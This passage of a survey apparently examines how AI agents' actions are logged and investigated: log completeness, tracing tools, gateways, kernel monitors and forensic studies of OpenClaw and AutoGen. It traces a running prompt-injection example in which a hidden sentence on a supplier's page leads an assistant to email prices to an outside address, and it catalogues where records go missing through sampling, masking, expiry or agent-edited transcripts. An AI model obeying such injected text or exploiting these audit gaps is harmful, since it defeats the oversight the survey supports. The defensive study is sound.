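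The model assumes that independent writers are accurate. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or refuses each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the record, yet every chain still verified. A similar crash on the firm's authorisation server could erase a real grant, and an auditor who believed the log was complete would then wrongly find a violation.

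With the database set to save each entry first, Shaw found no such losses in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. All the runs used one laptop, and none tested a power failure. The record also contained decisions that clients never received, or received too late to use, so it was a reliable list of decisions but not of actions.

Whether a writer counts as independent also depends on who is asking. In the email case, the gateway and the authorisation server belong to other teams at the same firm. That may satisfy the firm's internal auditors, but a customer could reasonably treat the whole firm as the audited party. All three logs would then come from that party, and the customer would need a record from outside the firm. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's action should sign a receipt for it. Nobody can forge such a receipt, but a customer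 who requests all of them cannot tell whether the operator of the receipt log has left some out. The customer could download the whole log or have receipts sent to several independent logs.

The other major assumption is that the audited party never invents actions. This may not hold after an attack. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log but acknowledges that the log cannot guarantee the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine. The three conditions would still be necessary if the party could invent actions, because inventing actions only adds to the histories an auditor has to rule out.

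However, tx-23 would become undecidable, like the fourth email, if the agent's own log entry could be false. Only that entry establishes that the agent sent tx-23. The gateway's log shows that the email came from the agent's account, but the fourth email shows that other people may use that account. A team has little reason to invent evidence against itself, though a bug or an attacker might create a false entry. If the gateway recorded the client identifier, an auditor would not have to rely on the agent's entry.

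### What would be sufficient

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. A gateway log could meet the first condition for emails that pass through the gateway while the agent sends others through a web form. The firm must also ensure that no relevant action can bypass the gateway.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes one way to make a record complete "by construction", which is to prevent any action from taking effect until the system has committed that action's log entry. Telling an agent to log its own actions is not enough, since a bug could cause it to skip an entry.

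Shaw's service partly follows this principle, because it gives no answer until it has saved the decision. If it cannot answer, a client set to fail closed refuses the tool call. By default, the client lets the call run and writes a marker to a local file, which leaves a trace of the action but no decision.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records, numbers the entries on each channel so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This works only for channels the system monitors.

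### The earlier "Auditable Agents" framework

Zhao and colleagues built on the framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which several of them had helped to write. It lists five things an auditor needs to judge a single action: a usable record of the action, its context (including retries and approvals), enough information to check it against a policy, the chain of responsibility, and protection of the record against alteration.

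Nian and colleagues' main formal result is that if a field required by a policy is missing from every relevant entry, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For instance, a log of tool calls with no approval field can't show whether users approved the calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it depends on the policy really requiring the field.

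*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) had already presented a more flexible method, which treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the rest to be checked later. In one example, the policy allows a hospital to share a patient's data with the patient's doctor for treatment, or with anyone if the patient has consented. If the log shows consent, the sharing complied with the policy, even if its purpose is unknown.

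The later paper fills two gaps in the framework. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on a scale from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. The agent's log in state E would get the top grade even though it has no entry for the fourth email. They also measure coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, but the log cannot supply the total number of actions. An independent record can, if every relevant action passes through it.

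Nian and colleagues offer some evidence that better records are practical. A layer they built themselves, which checked each tool call before it ran and wrote signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method either, but they suggest doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

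## Review of current tools: what they capture and what they leave out

An auditor needs a record that the agent's team did not write, and an investigator needs the text that the model read. Whether a company has either depends largely on where its tools record data. A tracing library runs inside the harness, a cloud provider logs calls where the model runs, a gateway sits between the two, and an operating-system monitor records activity on the underlying machine. Default settings also matter, because turning on a log after an attack does not recover the records it missed.

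### OpenTelemetry's shared fields

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a list of names and rules for the fields in a span. They record nothing themselves. A library inside the harness creates the spans, and a separate product stores them. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry divided the main fields like this:

| Span | Recorded by default | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested and model that answered, settings such as temperature and seed, token counts, reason for stopping | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
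| Agent invocation | Agent's name, identifier and version, conversation identifier, data source | System instructions, messages |
| Retrieval | Data source, number of results requested | Query text, identifiers and scores of the documents returned |
| Tool execution | Tool's name, type and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |

The last row depends on the application's developers. Application code often runs tools directly, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls the library misses. An email tool that nobody instrumented would leave no span.

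The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions still had "Development" status in late 2026, so names and rules can change. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for the gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June to develop them separately. By 21 August that repository had no official release.

Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what each OpenTelemetry release added: tool-call details in version 1.38, fields for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to connect models to tool servers) in 1.39, and the retrieval span in 1.40. But OpenTelemetry's guidance is that libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields until the user sets an environment variable. A company can therefore update its library, read the current documentation and still have no standard retrieval span for the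 supplier's page.

The drafts are closing some other gaps. Wang lists planning and memory among the operations the current conventions cover, so the assistant's memory write, which had no operation of its own in the spring, can now have a span if the framework implements the draft.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the text itself. The default is to record none. A company can also put the text on the spans, which suits test environments. The third option is to store the text elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage allows separate access rules, so an engineer can study response times without being able to read customers' messages. If the library offers an upload hook, the hook should run even for traces that sampling discards. The hidden sentence could then survive without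 its trace, though an investigator would need some other way to connect it to the second email.

On 28 November 2026, *Gen AI*, the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's main registry, had no field for provenance or human approval. The list marks its entries as moved, so the new repository may have gained fields that it lacks. The nearest thing to provenance is in the captured messages, where each message has a role and a tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. If the assistant fetched the supplier's page with a tool, the captured prompt would show which fetch brought in the hidden sentence, but not what the sentence influenced. Even the identifier can disappear once compaction or a memory write turns the page into a summary.

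Approvals have no such partial substitute. TinyFish points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it, and that nothing links an approval to the action it covered. Zhao and colleagues require that link when a policy calls for a person to approve each action. In May 2026, eeee2345's *OTEP* (an OpenTelemetry enhancement proposal) suggested five fields for a threat detector's verdict, including an action field with the values allow, block, warn and ask. "Ask" would record that a person was asked to decide, but not what they answered. A maintainer redirected the discussion to the new repository, and eeee2345 closed the proposal the same day.

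### Tracing platforms

Tracing platforms store traces and display them to developers. Two examples are LangSmith, made by LangChain, and Langfuse, which companies can also host themselves. Their defaults are much more useful to an investigator than OpenTelemetry's. According to LangChain's November 2026 documentation, LangSmith's integrations with popular frameworks capture inputs, outputs and metadata without code changes. LangSmith logged every trace by default in October (LangChain, *Set a sampling rate for traces*), as did Langfuse in September (Langfuse, *Sampling*). Langfuse's function wrapper also stores inputs and outputs unless someone turns that off.

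With either platform, the trace of the supplier attack would probably contain the page text, the full prompt of each model call and the arguments of both emails. An investigator could search the trace for the outside address and find it in the page text. The trace would still lack the Trigger edge from the page to the email.

They also record only code that someone has instrumented. Since version 4 of its Python library, Langfuse exports only spans that it created, that have generative-AI fields or that come from a known AI library. This keeps traces readable by leaving out most spans for web requests, databases and queues. The second email would still appear if the harness wrapped its email tool in an accepted span. But in an attack like the one in *Silent Egress*, where the data leaves in a request to an outside server, the clearest evidence may be an ordinary web-request span, which the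 filter drops.

Filtering can also break the structure of a trace. If a filter excludes a span but Langfuse keeps its children, they still carry the missing parent's identifier. Langfuse (2026) reported in July that a search for spans without parents could therefore find no top-level requests, even though the data was there. Newer versions of its libraries mark the highest surviving span as the root, which fixes the search but does not restore the missing span. If a custom filter removes the root, Langfuse also loses the root's input and output.

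Masking can damage an investigation more than filtering does. LangChain offers settings that hide all inputs and outputs, and others that replace matching text before it leaves the application. Its sample patterns mask email addresses, phone numbers, full names, credit card numbers and US social security numbers. On the supplier trace, the email pattern would erase the attacker's address from both the page text and the email's arguments, removing the one detail that connects them. A mask that kept the domain name would preserve much of the evidence. CNOE (2026), an agent platform project, specified in May that its exporter should blank the entire input and output of certain tools.

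How long the text survives varies between products and between plans:

| Product | How long it keeps the text of prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| LangSmith, base tier | 14 days (December 2025) |
| LangSmith, extended tier | Up to 180 days for traces recorded from 14 September 2026 |
| Langfuse Cloud | 30 days, 90 days or 3 years of access, depending on the plan |
| Langfuse, self-hosted | Indefinitely, unless the company sets a limit |
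| PostHog | 30 days; the rest of the event stays |

The first figure comes from LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?*, the Langfuse figures from Langfuse's *Data Retention*, and the last from *Data retention* by PostHog, an analytics service that also records model calls. LangChain's general overview of LangSmith gives only the 180-day figure and refers readers to the billing page for tier details.

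In November 2026, LangChain said that most LangSmith traces use the base tier. A trace moves to the extended tier, which keeps it longer, if, for example, it matches an automation rule or an automatic evaluator scores it. LangChain considers such traces more interesting, though customers can turn these upgrades off. But the trace of an unnoticed injection looks ordinary, so it is likely to be among the first deleted. The monitoring graphs stay accurate after traces are deleted because they use metadata, so a customer could still see how many requests it handled on the day of the attack without being able to read any of them.

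Short retention is a particular problem when an instruction passes through memory. If the assistant stores the supplier's false note on one day and acts on it two months later, a base-tier trace of the first session will already have been deleted. None of these retention settings implements Shah and Kathrotia's rule that a company should keep any turn that led to a memory entry for as long as the entry is live. A company can approximate the rule by copying traces into a LangSmith dataset, which has no expiry date, but it would have to know in advance which ones to copy.

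### Logs from the model's host

A cloud provider that hosts the model can record each call without any help from the harness. This makes it a better source for an auditor than the harness's own trace, though the text is usually off by default. The settings below come from the three largest providers' documentation as it stood in 2025, and they may have changed since:

| Provider | Recorded without the text | Recording the text |
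|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | CloudTrail, Amazon's account-wide audit log, lists who called which model and when | Off by default; once on, it covers full requests and responses for an account in one region |
| Azure OpenAI | Request logs with times and status codes, after the customer creates a diagnostic setting | Not in those logs; customers can add a gateway that captures it |
| Google Vertex AI | Administrative changes; most records of data access are off by default | Off by default; once on, it copies a chosen share of requests and responses to a database |

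With text logging on, the log entry for the second model call would contain both the prompt, including the hidden sentence, and the model's response, including the request to email the outside address. These are the two ends of the missing Trigger edge. The entry would not record the edge itself, but a reader could see both ends together without matching identifiers.

The provider cannot see what the harness does with the model's output. The provider's log contains the model's request to send an email, but the harness may have refused the request, changed it or run it twice. The provider sees text written to memory only when it comes back in a later prompt. If the company uses models from two providers, each provider sees only the calls to its own models.

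### Enterprise audit logs

Ready-made office assistants write to the vendor's audit system, which the customer cannot instrument. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, the Microsoft 365 audit record for a Copilot interaction includes the user, the time, the application, identifiers for the conversation and its messages, and the files and other resources that Copilot used, with their sensitivity labels. It also has flags for detected jailbreak attempts and for detected cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The record does not include the text of the prompt and answer, which Microsoft stores separately and which investigators with the right permissions can search.

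For the supplier attack, the list of resources would help more than the flags. A flag appears only if Microsoft's classifier recognised the injection, in which case the product may have blocked it anyway. If the list is complete, it shows an investigator which documents to read, but a fault reported in 2025 let Copilot read files without listing them. The list also does not record which document led to which sentence or action.

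Vendors have sometimes released agent products before their audit logs covered them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers a compliance interface that lets a company export conversations and activity to its own archive. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser, which can act on web pages for the user, in October 2025, it told businesses that Atlas did not yet send logs to that interface. Anthropic's guidance in early 2026 said that activity in Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer, did not appear in its audit logs, compliance interface or data exports, and advised against using it for regulated work. Both companies update these products often, so either gap may have closed. A security team that had connected its archive to a vendor's chat product could easily have assumed that the archive also recorded what the vendor's agents did.

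### Gateways in front of models and tool servers

A gateway is a server through which a company routes its calls to models, tool servers or both. Unlike a tracing library, it needs no code inside each application, and a different team can run it. It can therefore keep an independent record, but only of the calls that pass through it.

The gateway from LangWatch, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI applications, stores one trace per request, including the text of the request and the response, according to LangWatch's *Retention*. The hidden sentence and the model's request for the second email are therefore in the same record, as in a cloud provider's log. But the supplier request involves three model calls, so if each reaches the gateway as a separate request, the gateway stores three traces. An investigator then has to group them by user and time, unless the harness passes along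 a common identifier.

LangWatch's rule has an exception. If a successful request on its two main chat routes returns no output, uses no completion tokens and costs nothing, the gateway stores no trace of it. Such a request can hardly have caused an email, so little evidence is lost. But an auditor checking that every request has a trace would have to allow for this gap, and could not tell whether a missing trace was deleted or never stored.

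Like the cloud provider, a model gateway does not record what the harness does afterwards. A tool gateway can, because it handles the call to the email tool, including the recipient and body, but it does not receive the prompt. Mishra and Sharad's delegation identifier can join the two records. So can the method defined in the MCP conventions, in which the harness passes a trace identifier to the tool server, though Wang cautions that tool servers may not support this yet.

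### Operating-system capture

Monitors that run below the application are the hardest to bypass. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator run small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can observe every process start, file open and network connection, whichever library or script is responsible. But they cannot show why an agent opened a file, because the reason is in an encrypted conversation with a model.

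*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two views. It reads the agent's traffic with the model at the encryption library, capturing outgoing messages just before encryption and incoming ones just after decryption, while also collecting kernel events. It joins the streams by following which process started which, looking for events shortly after a model response, and matching details such as file names and commands between the response and the event. A second language model reads the combined record and writes an explanation.

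Zheng and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 3%. In one case study, a coding agent followed planted instructions and read the computer's list of user accounts, and the combined record covered the attack from the model's response through to the file access. The case studies show that the method can work, but there are too few of them to estimate a detection rate.

AgentSight suits coding agents because most of what they do happens on the local machine. The supplier assistant is harder to monitor because both of its emails go to the same mail service, so at the kernel level they appear as two similar connections to a familiar server. To find the outside address, AgentSight would also have to read the traffic with the mail service. It cannot monitor an agent that runs on a vendor's computers, and it cannot read the text if the application uses an encryption library it does not support.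 AgentSight also has to infer the match between a response and an event from timing and wording. This links the model's request to the action fairly well but does not trace the request back to the hidden sentence.

Because the monitor is outside the harness, a bug in the harness's logging does not affect it, but an attacker who gained administrator rights on the machine could still switch it off.

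### Research schemas

Researchers have proposed log formats that record more than the commercial ones. AgentTrace divides its log into three kinds of entry. Operational entries cover method calls, their arguments and their timing. Cognitive entries hold prompts, outputs and any reasoning the model wrote. Contextual entries cover the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. These contextual entries are close to what Langfuse filters out, so an AgentTrace log could show a direct request to an attacker's server that a default Langfuse trace would lack.

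All three kinds share trace identifiers, so an investigator can read them as one sequence. AgentTrace records that sequence but not how its parts depend on each other, and it runs in the same process as the agent. Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records go further by listing the inputs to each action and the sources behind each memory entry. No commercial product described here has an equivalent by default. However, their format has so far been used only on test trajectories, while LangSmith and Langfuse must handle the volume and cost of live traffic.

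### Sampling, truncation and missing identifiers

A tool may support every field an investigator needs and still have an incomplete record of a particular attack. Sampling is the most predictable cause. Langfuse decides once per trace, so a discarded trace loses all its spans. At a rate of 20%, a company has a one in five chance of keeping the supplier trace. An attack that passes through memory needs at least two traces, one for the session that read the page and one for the session that sent the prices. If the tool samples them independently at rate *p*, then

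*P(both traces survive) = p × p*

which is 4% at a rate of 20%, and 56% even at 75%. LangSmith also allows different rates for different parts of an application. If it keeps half of the traces from one part and a quarter from another, an attack that crosses between them has a one in eight chance of leaving both.

Sampling suspicious traces at a higher rate would help, but the sampler often has to decide too early. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a library should supply at the start of a span for samplers to use. These are the operation, provider, model and server address for a model call, and only the operation name for a tool call. All of these fields are the same for the two emails. A system that waits for the trace to finish can make a better decision, but it must hold all the data until then.

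Volume limits remove records less randomly. LangSmith accepts only the first 25,000 runs (its name for spans) in a trace, so the record of a very long task lacks the end, which is often where the harmful action is. LangSmith also rejects data beyond certain hourly limits. Its library retries, but LangChain warns that retries may fail if an application stays over the limit for long. Splunk's tracing product drops spans once a customer exceeds their volume allowance. A burst of activity by a hijacked agent could push an application past such a limit.

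Truncation affects the longest texts, which for a pipeline are usually the prompts. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists a maximum of 65,532 bytes per field for spans sent through the Cloud Trace interface, and Splunk's default limit for a whole span is 64 kB. At roughly four bytes per token, English text reaches either limit after about 16,000 tokens, and coding agents often send much longer prompts. Each prompt starts with the same instructions and early messages, so software that keeps only the beginning of the text would record that opening repeatedly and omit the page the agent had just read.

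A trace may be cut before it reaches the tool that displays it. Trigger.dev's *Increased OTel attribute limits* explains that the company, which runs background jobs for other applications, had been truncating large AI payloads on their way to Langfuse. The company now offers a limit of 131,072 bytes. Whole batches can also disappear. Langfuse's cloud service accepts up to 5 MB per request, and the CNOE project found that its own Langfuse server was rejecting oversized batches without any sign of this in the user interface. LangSmith's batch masking holds runs in memory until the buffer is full or, by default, until five seconds have passed since the last run arrived, so a program that exits without flushing the buffer may lose them.

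Missing identifiers leave the records intact but unconnected. LangSmith records each user message and the agent's response as a separate trace, and links the traces of a session only if the application supplies a thread identifier. Neither a thread identifier nor OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier would normally connect the session that read the supplier's page with the one that emailed the prices a week later. The mail service's log typically has no trace identifier, so an investigator has to match its entries by time and recipient. This is easy for one email to an unusual address but, as Mishra and Sharad's simulations suggest, much harder when many agents share an account.

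The table below sets the supplier attack against each capture point, on the assumption that sampling, truncation and masking have removed nothing.

| Capture point | Hidden sentence | Second email | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, default | Absent | Tool name and call identifier, no recipient | Shared trace identifier |
| OpenTelemetry, content on | In the captured prompt | Recipient and body | Shared trace identifier and matching text |
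| LangSmith or Langfuse, default | In the captured prompt | Recipient and body, if the harness traces the tool | Shared trace identifier and matching text |
| Cloud provider's log, default | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
| Cloud provider's log, text on (where offered) | In the logged prompt | The model's request, but not the delivery | Same log entry |
| Microsoft 365 audit record, for a Copilot version of the attack | No text; a flag if the classifier caught it | Text of the request absent; the mail log may show the delivery | User, time and list of resources |
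| Model gateway | In the logged prompt | The model's request, but not the delivery | Same log entry |
| Tool gateway | Absent, unless it also handles the fetch | Recipient and body | A delegation or trace identifier, if the harness passes one |
| AgentSight | In the decrypted model traffic | A connection to the mail service; the text if it can read that traffic | Process, timing and matching text |
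| AgentTrace | In the cognitive entries | Recipient and body | Shared trace identifier |
| Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records | Source, labels and hash; the text is in the stored transcript | Tool, arguments and approval | Recorded list of inputs |

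## Forensic examination: what evidence an installed agent leaves behind

Someone who installs an agent on their own computer may never set up a tracing platform or a gateway. Without either, an investigator must rely after an incident on what the agent wrote to disk for its own use. Digital forensics means recovering and interpreting such traces rigorously enough to withstand a challenge in court or from a regulator. Researchers install the software on a clean machine, use it in known ways and catalogue the files it leaves, so that investigators know where to look.

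### The OpenClaw study

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run shell commands, control a browser, send email and carry out scheduled tasks. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

Gruber and Hilgert installed version 2026.2.2-3 in a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux and read the source code to learn where the program stores its data. They performed one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent, and saved an image of the disk after each. A script compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that was new, missing, renamed or changed. After filtering out unrelated system activity, they checked the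 contents of the remaining files against their own inputs.

Almost all the evidence was in one hidden folder. Gruber and Hilgert sort it into five "planes", each covering one aspect of the agent:

| Plane | Question it helps answer | Main artefacts | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the model interpret the request? | Reasoning text in the session transcripts, records of model changes | The model's provider decides how much reasoning to return |
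| Identity and configuration | Which model, tools and permissions did the agent have? | Settings file and its backups, persona files, credentials | The list of tools offered to the model may survive only in temporary logs |
| Knowledge and recall | What did the agent know at the time? | Daily memory files, a curated memory file, a user profile, a search index | The files may have changed since the incident |
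| Communication | Who wrote to the agent, and what could they see? | Transcripts, received media, channel settings | Details of the sender vary between messaging apps |
| Actions and effects | What did the agent do, and did anyone ask for it? | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs and their run logs, sub-agent records | The register of sub-agents may drop an entry after an hour |

The session transcripts are the richest source of evidence and contribute to every plane. In the version tested, each transcript was a text file with one entry per line, and every entry included its own identifier and its parent's. A tool call included its arguments, and the matching result repeated the call's identifier. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript, so an investigator could still read it.

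Scheduled-job logs help identify actions that no user message preceded. Sub-agent transcripts are easier to misread because they label the main agent's instructions as user messages. An investigator who missed the record of the hand-off could attribute those instructions to the agent's owner.

Explicit identifiers also help show that a finding is more than a good guess. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, asked two language models to reconstruct where information had come from in 64 checkable cases from saved runs of a simulated banking agent. Both models gave more well-supported answers when the logs explicitly linked each citation to a record. Renaming the identifiers without adding those links did not consistently help. OpenClaw's tool calls and results have such a link, but its lists of available tools do not, so an investigator has to match those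 lists to a session by time.

### The supplier attack on an OpenClaw machine

If the buyer's assistant was the tested version of OpenClaw and it fetched the supplier's page with a tool, the transcript should contain the hidden sentence in the tool result, followed by both email calls with their recipients and bodies. This is about as much as a tracing platform would capture, and the buyer would not have had to configure anything.

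The transcript also contains more than the buyer saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer, not the reasoning or tool details. An investigator could use this difference to show that the buyer was not told about the second email.

The delayed version of the attack, in which the assistant saves a false note and acts on it a week later, is harder to reconstruct. OpenClaw instructs the model to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of a session. The transcript records those reads if the model uses the file-reading tool. But OpenClaw inserts the curated memory file into the prompt without a tool call. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted, though Gruber and Hilgert found that the list could be missing or describe only the latest state.

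If the false note was in the curated file, the second session's transcript might therefore contain the email but no trace of the note. The investigator could find the note on disk and search older transcripts for the tool call that wrote it, but would still have to infer that the model had the note in its context when it sent the prices, because OpenClaw does not store the full prompt. The execution-provenance graph would then be missing even some of its Use edges, which a harness could easily log.

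The model's reasoning may offer a lead. Gruber and Hilgert found the reasoning summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but they also cite tests in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. If a summary named the supplier's page, the investigator would know where to look, but the page could have influenced the model even if the summary didn't mention it.

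Gruber and Hilgert propose classifying each action by how far the agent acted on its own: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The second email does not fit this scale well, because the instruction came from a third party. An investigator who classified it as "initiated by the agent" would omit the attacker's role.

### Traces that expire or change

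The tested version of OpenClaw kept its runtime logs in the system's temporary folder. When it started up or someone changed the logging settings, it deleted any log file more than 24 hours old. An administrator who restarted a misbehaving agent two days after an attack could therefore destroy the logs from the day of the attack.

Those logs contain a second record of each tool call. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert's extraction tool looks for such mismatches. The check works only until the logs expire. It is also weaker than a comparison with an independent record, because OpenClaw writes both files and an attacker who controls the machine could alter both.

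The agent can change some of the evidence itself. It writes its own memory files and deletes one of its setup files after first use. An agent that can run shell commands outside a sandbox could probably edit its transcripts too. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to "treat disk access as the trust boundary" and to run agents under separate user accounts for stronger isolation.

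Other local agents have similar weaknesses. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that only ordinary file permissions protect the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code from tampering, and recommends sending agent logs to protected storage. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a tool for security teams, maps the files left by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Antigravity CLI. Programs running as the same user can often read these files, so they are useful to intruders as well as investigators.

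Forensic catalogues also go out of date. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, by October 2026 the program wrote new transcripts to a database for each agent and kept the old files only as archives or for import. OpenClaw's *Logging* describes a new location for the runtime logs, though the program still deletes them after 24 hours. An investigator who followed the study's file paths on a current installation could miss the live transcript.

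OpenClaw has since added an audit ledger, which records agent runs and tool actions by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. It would show that the email tool ran twice, but it excludes tool arguments and message text. OpenClaw's *Audit history* also warns that a full queue, a storage failure or a crash can lose entries: "Absence of a row proves nothing." The ledger therefore has the completeness problem that Zhao and colleagues describe. It could help an investigator find the right minute in a transcript, but it could not show that the agent sent no other email.

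The study shows which traces OpenClaw leaves after ordinary use by people who know what they typed. Gruber and Hilgert did not attack the agent, measure how long the traces last, or examine main memory or network traffic. A missing file also does not always show that an action did not happen, because the model chooses how to carry out a request. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a text file instead.

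### An agent framework that left much less

OpenClaw needs its transcripts to rebuild the model's context for later turns, so it leaves useful evidence in normal operation. Other agent software may not need transcripts. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) examines a framework in which several agents exchange messages to complete a task.

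Walker and colleagues used a Windows 10 virtual machine and two agents running on GPT-3.5. One agent stood in for the user and judged the other's answers. The three tasks were to write code that counts prime numbers, to write a marketing email for car insurance that could double as phishing, and to give examples of C++ code that might crash a program. They recorded network traffic during each task, stopped the program after three messages, and immediately saved the machine's disk and memory.

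The disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen. The script that started the task contained the user's first prompt. Network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but Walker and colleagues did not try to decrypt it. Memory sometimes contained fragments of the model's responses, though which fragments survived varied between tasks. AutoGen had deprecated its logging function, so the conversation between the agents left little on disk.

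Walker and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to tie a particular output to the machine, and that distinguishing a person's prompts from an agent's needed more research. They reached these conclusions even though they had captured memory right after each task, a better opportunity than most investigators get.

The contrast with OpenClaw partly reflects what each team looked for. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the AutoGen study did not treat reasoning traces or structured records of actions as categories of evidence. They also sorted the findings from that study and from one of the ChatGPT mobile app into their own five planes. Every AI-specific artefact fitted, though this is a fairly easy test to pass because the planes are so broad. The planes are more useful as a checklist, because an investigator who finds one empty can ask whether the software wrote nothing there or nobody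 looked.

### How the evidence changes with access

The OpenClaw study assumes that the investigator has the machine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process model whose first step is to establish what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the AI model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployed application, such as its prompts, logs and tool calls, but not the AI model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

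They illustrate the model with an invented case. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Phase | Model provider (white-box) | Firm using the assistant (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Prompts, logs, retrieval store, tool calls, policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
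| Preservation | Signed hashes of weights and data | Dated snapshots of stores that keep changing | Transcripts and reported version names |
| Analysis | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | Finds that a suspect retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the steering | Shows a harmful pattern but cannot separate the possible causes |
| Confidence reported | High | Medium | Low |

The confidence ranking depends on the cause Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose for their example, poisoned training data, which leaves its evidence with the provider. In the supplier attack, the important evidence is the page text, the prompt and the email arguments, which the buyer's company is more likely to hold. The model's weights would not show what was on the page, so a provider that kept no prompts might learn less about an injection than the company using its model.

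An outside observer with only the second email could not identify its cause.

### What to collect first

Investigators conventionally start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems, from most to least fleeting. The last column applies it to OpenClaw with a hosted model.

| Evidence | How an investigator can lose it | On an OpenClaw machine |
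|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory, including the KV cache | The server overwrites it within or between requests | Held by the model's provider |
| 2. The assembled prompt | It goes with the request unless something logs it | Not stored in full |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Nobody was capturing them at the time | Outside the study's scope |
| 4. The harness's working memory | The process ends or the machine restarts | Outside the study's scope |
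| 5. Serving and inference logs | Logging was off, or the logs expired | Runtime logs, deleted after 24 hours |
| 6. Retrieval stores | Documents change or leave the store | Search index over the memory files |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | The harness did not record them, or the agent changed them | Transcripts, memory files, job logs |
| 8. Model weights | Fairly stable, but most investigators cannot reach them | Held by the model's provider |
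| 9. Training data and its history | The most stable, but usually out of reach | Held by the model's developer |

The order is a reasonable guide, but evidence in a later layer can disappear first. OpenClaw's register of sub-agents is in the seventh layer, yet it can lose an entry within an hour, sooner than the logs in the fifth layer disappear. An investigator should check the installation's retention settings before deciding which evidence can wait.

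Evidence from the first three layers usually exists only if someone set up a way to capture it beforehand. Ordinary memory forensics can in principle recover the fourth, though current tools are poor at interpreting an AI framework's data in a memory image. The weights and training data last much longer, but the provider normally holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe this as an inversion between volatility and reach. They call their workflow a first scaffold because nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations.

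### Dependence on the provider

An investigator without access to the model has to ask the provider for records, and there is no standard procedure for doing so. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend asking early, because the provider may update or retire the model without notice. They identify model version attestation as a missing capability. It would provide a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it.

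A version name in an OpenClaw transcript falls short of this, because it records what the software requested or the provider reported. If the provider has changed the model since the attack, rerunning the supplier request with and without the hidden sentence would test a different model from the one that sent the email. The reruns could show that the sentence can cause such an email, but they would be weaker evidence that it caused this one. Encrypted reasoning also leaves the investigator dependent on the provider, because the investigator can preserve the encrypted text but cannot read it.

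Running the model locally removes some of these obstacles, because the investigator can copy the weights along with the rest of the disk, but no outside provider then has a log to compare with the local files. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) looked for prompt histories and other traces left on disk and in memory by three programs for running models locally (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp). Murtuza warns that offline use can create a blind spot for investigators.

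## Incident reports and surveys: what went unseen in live systems

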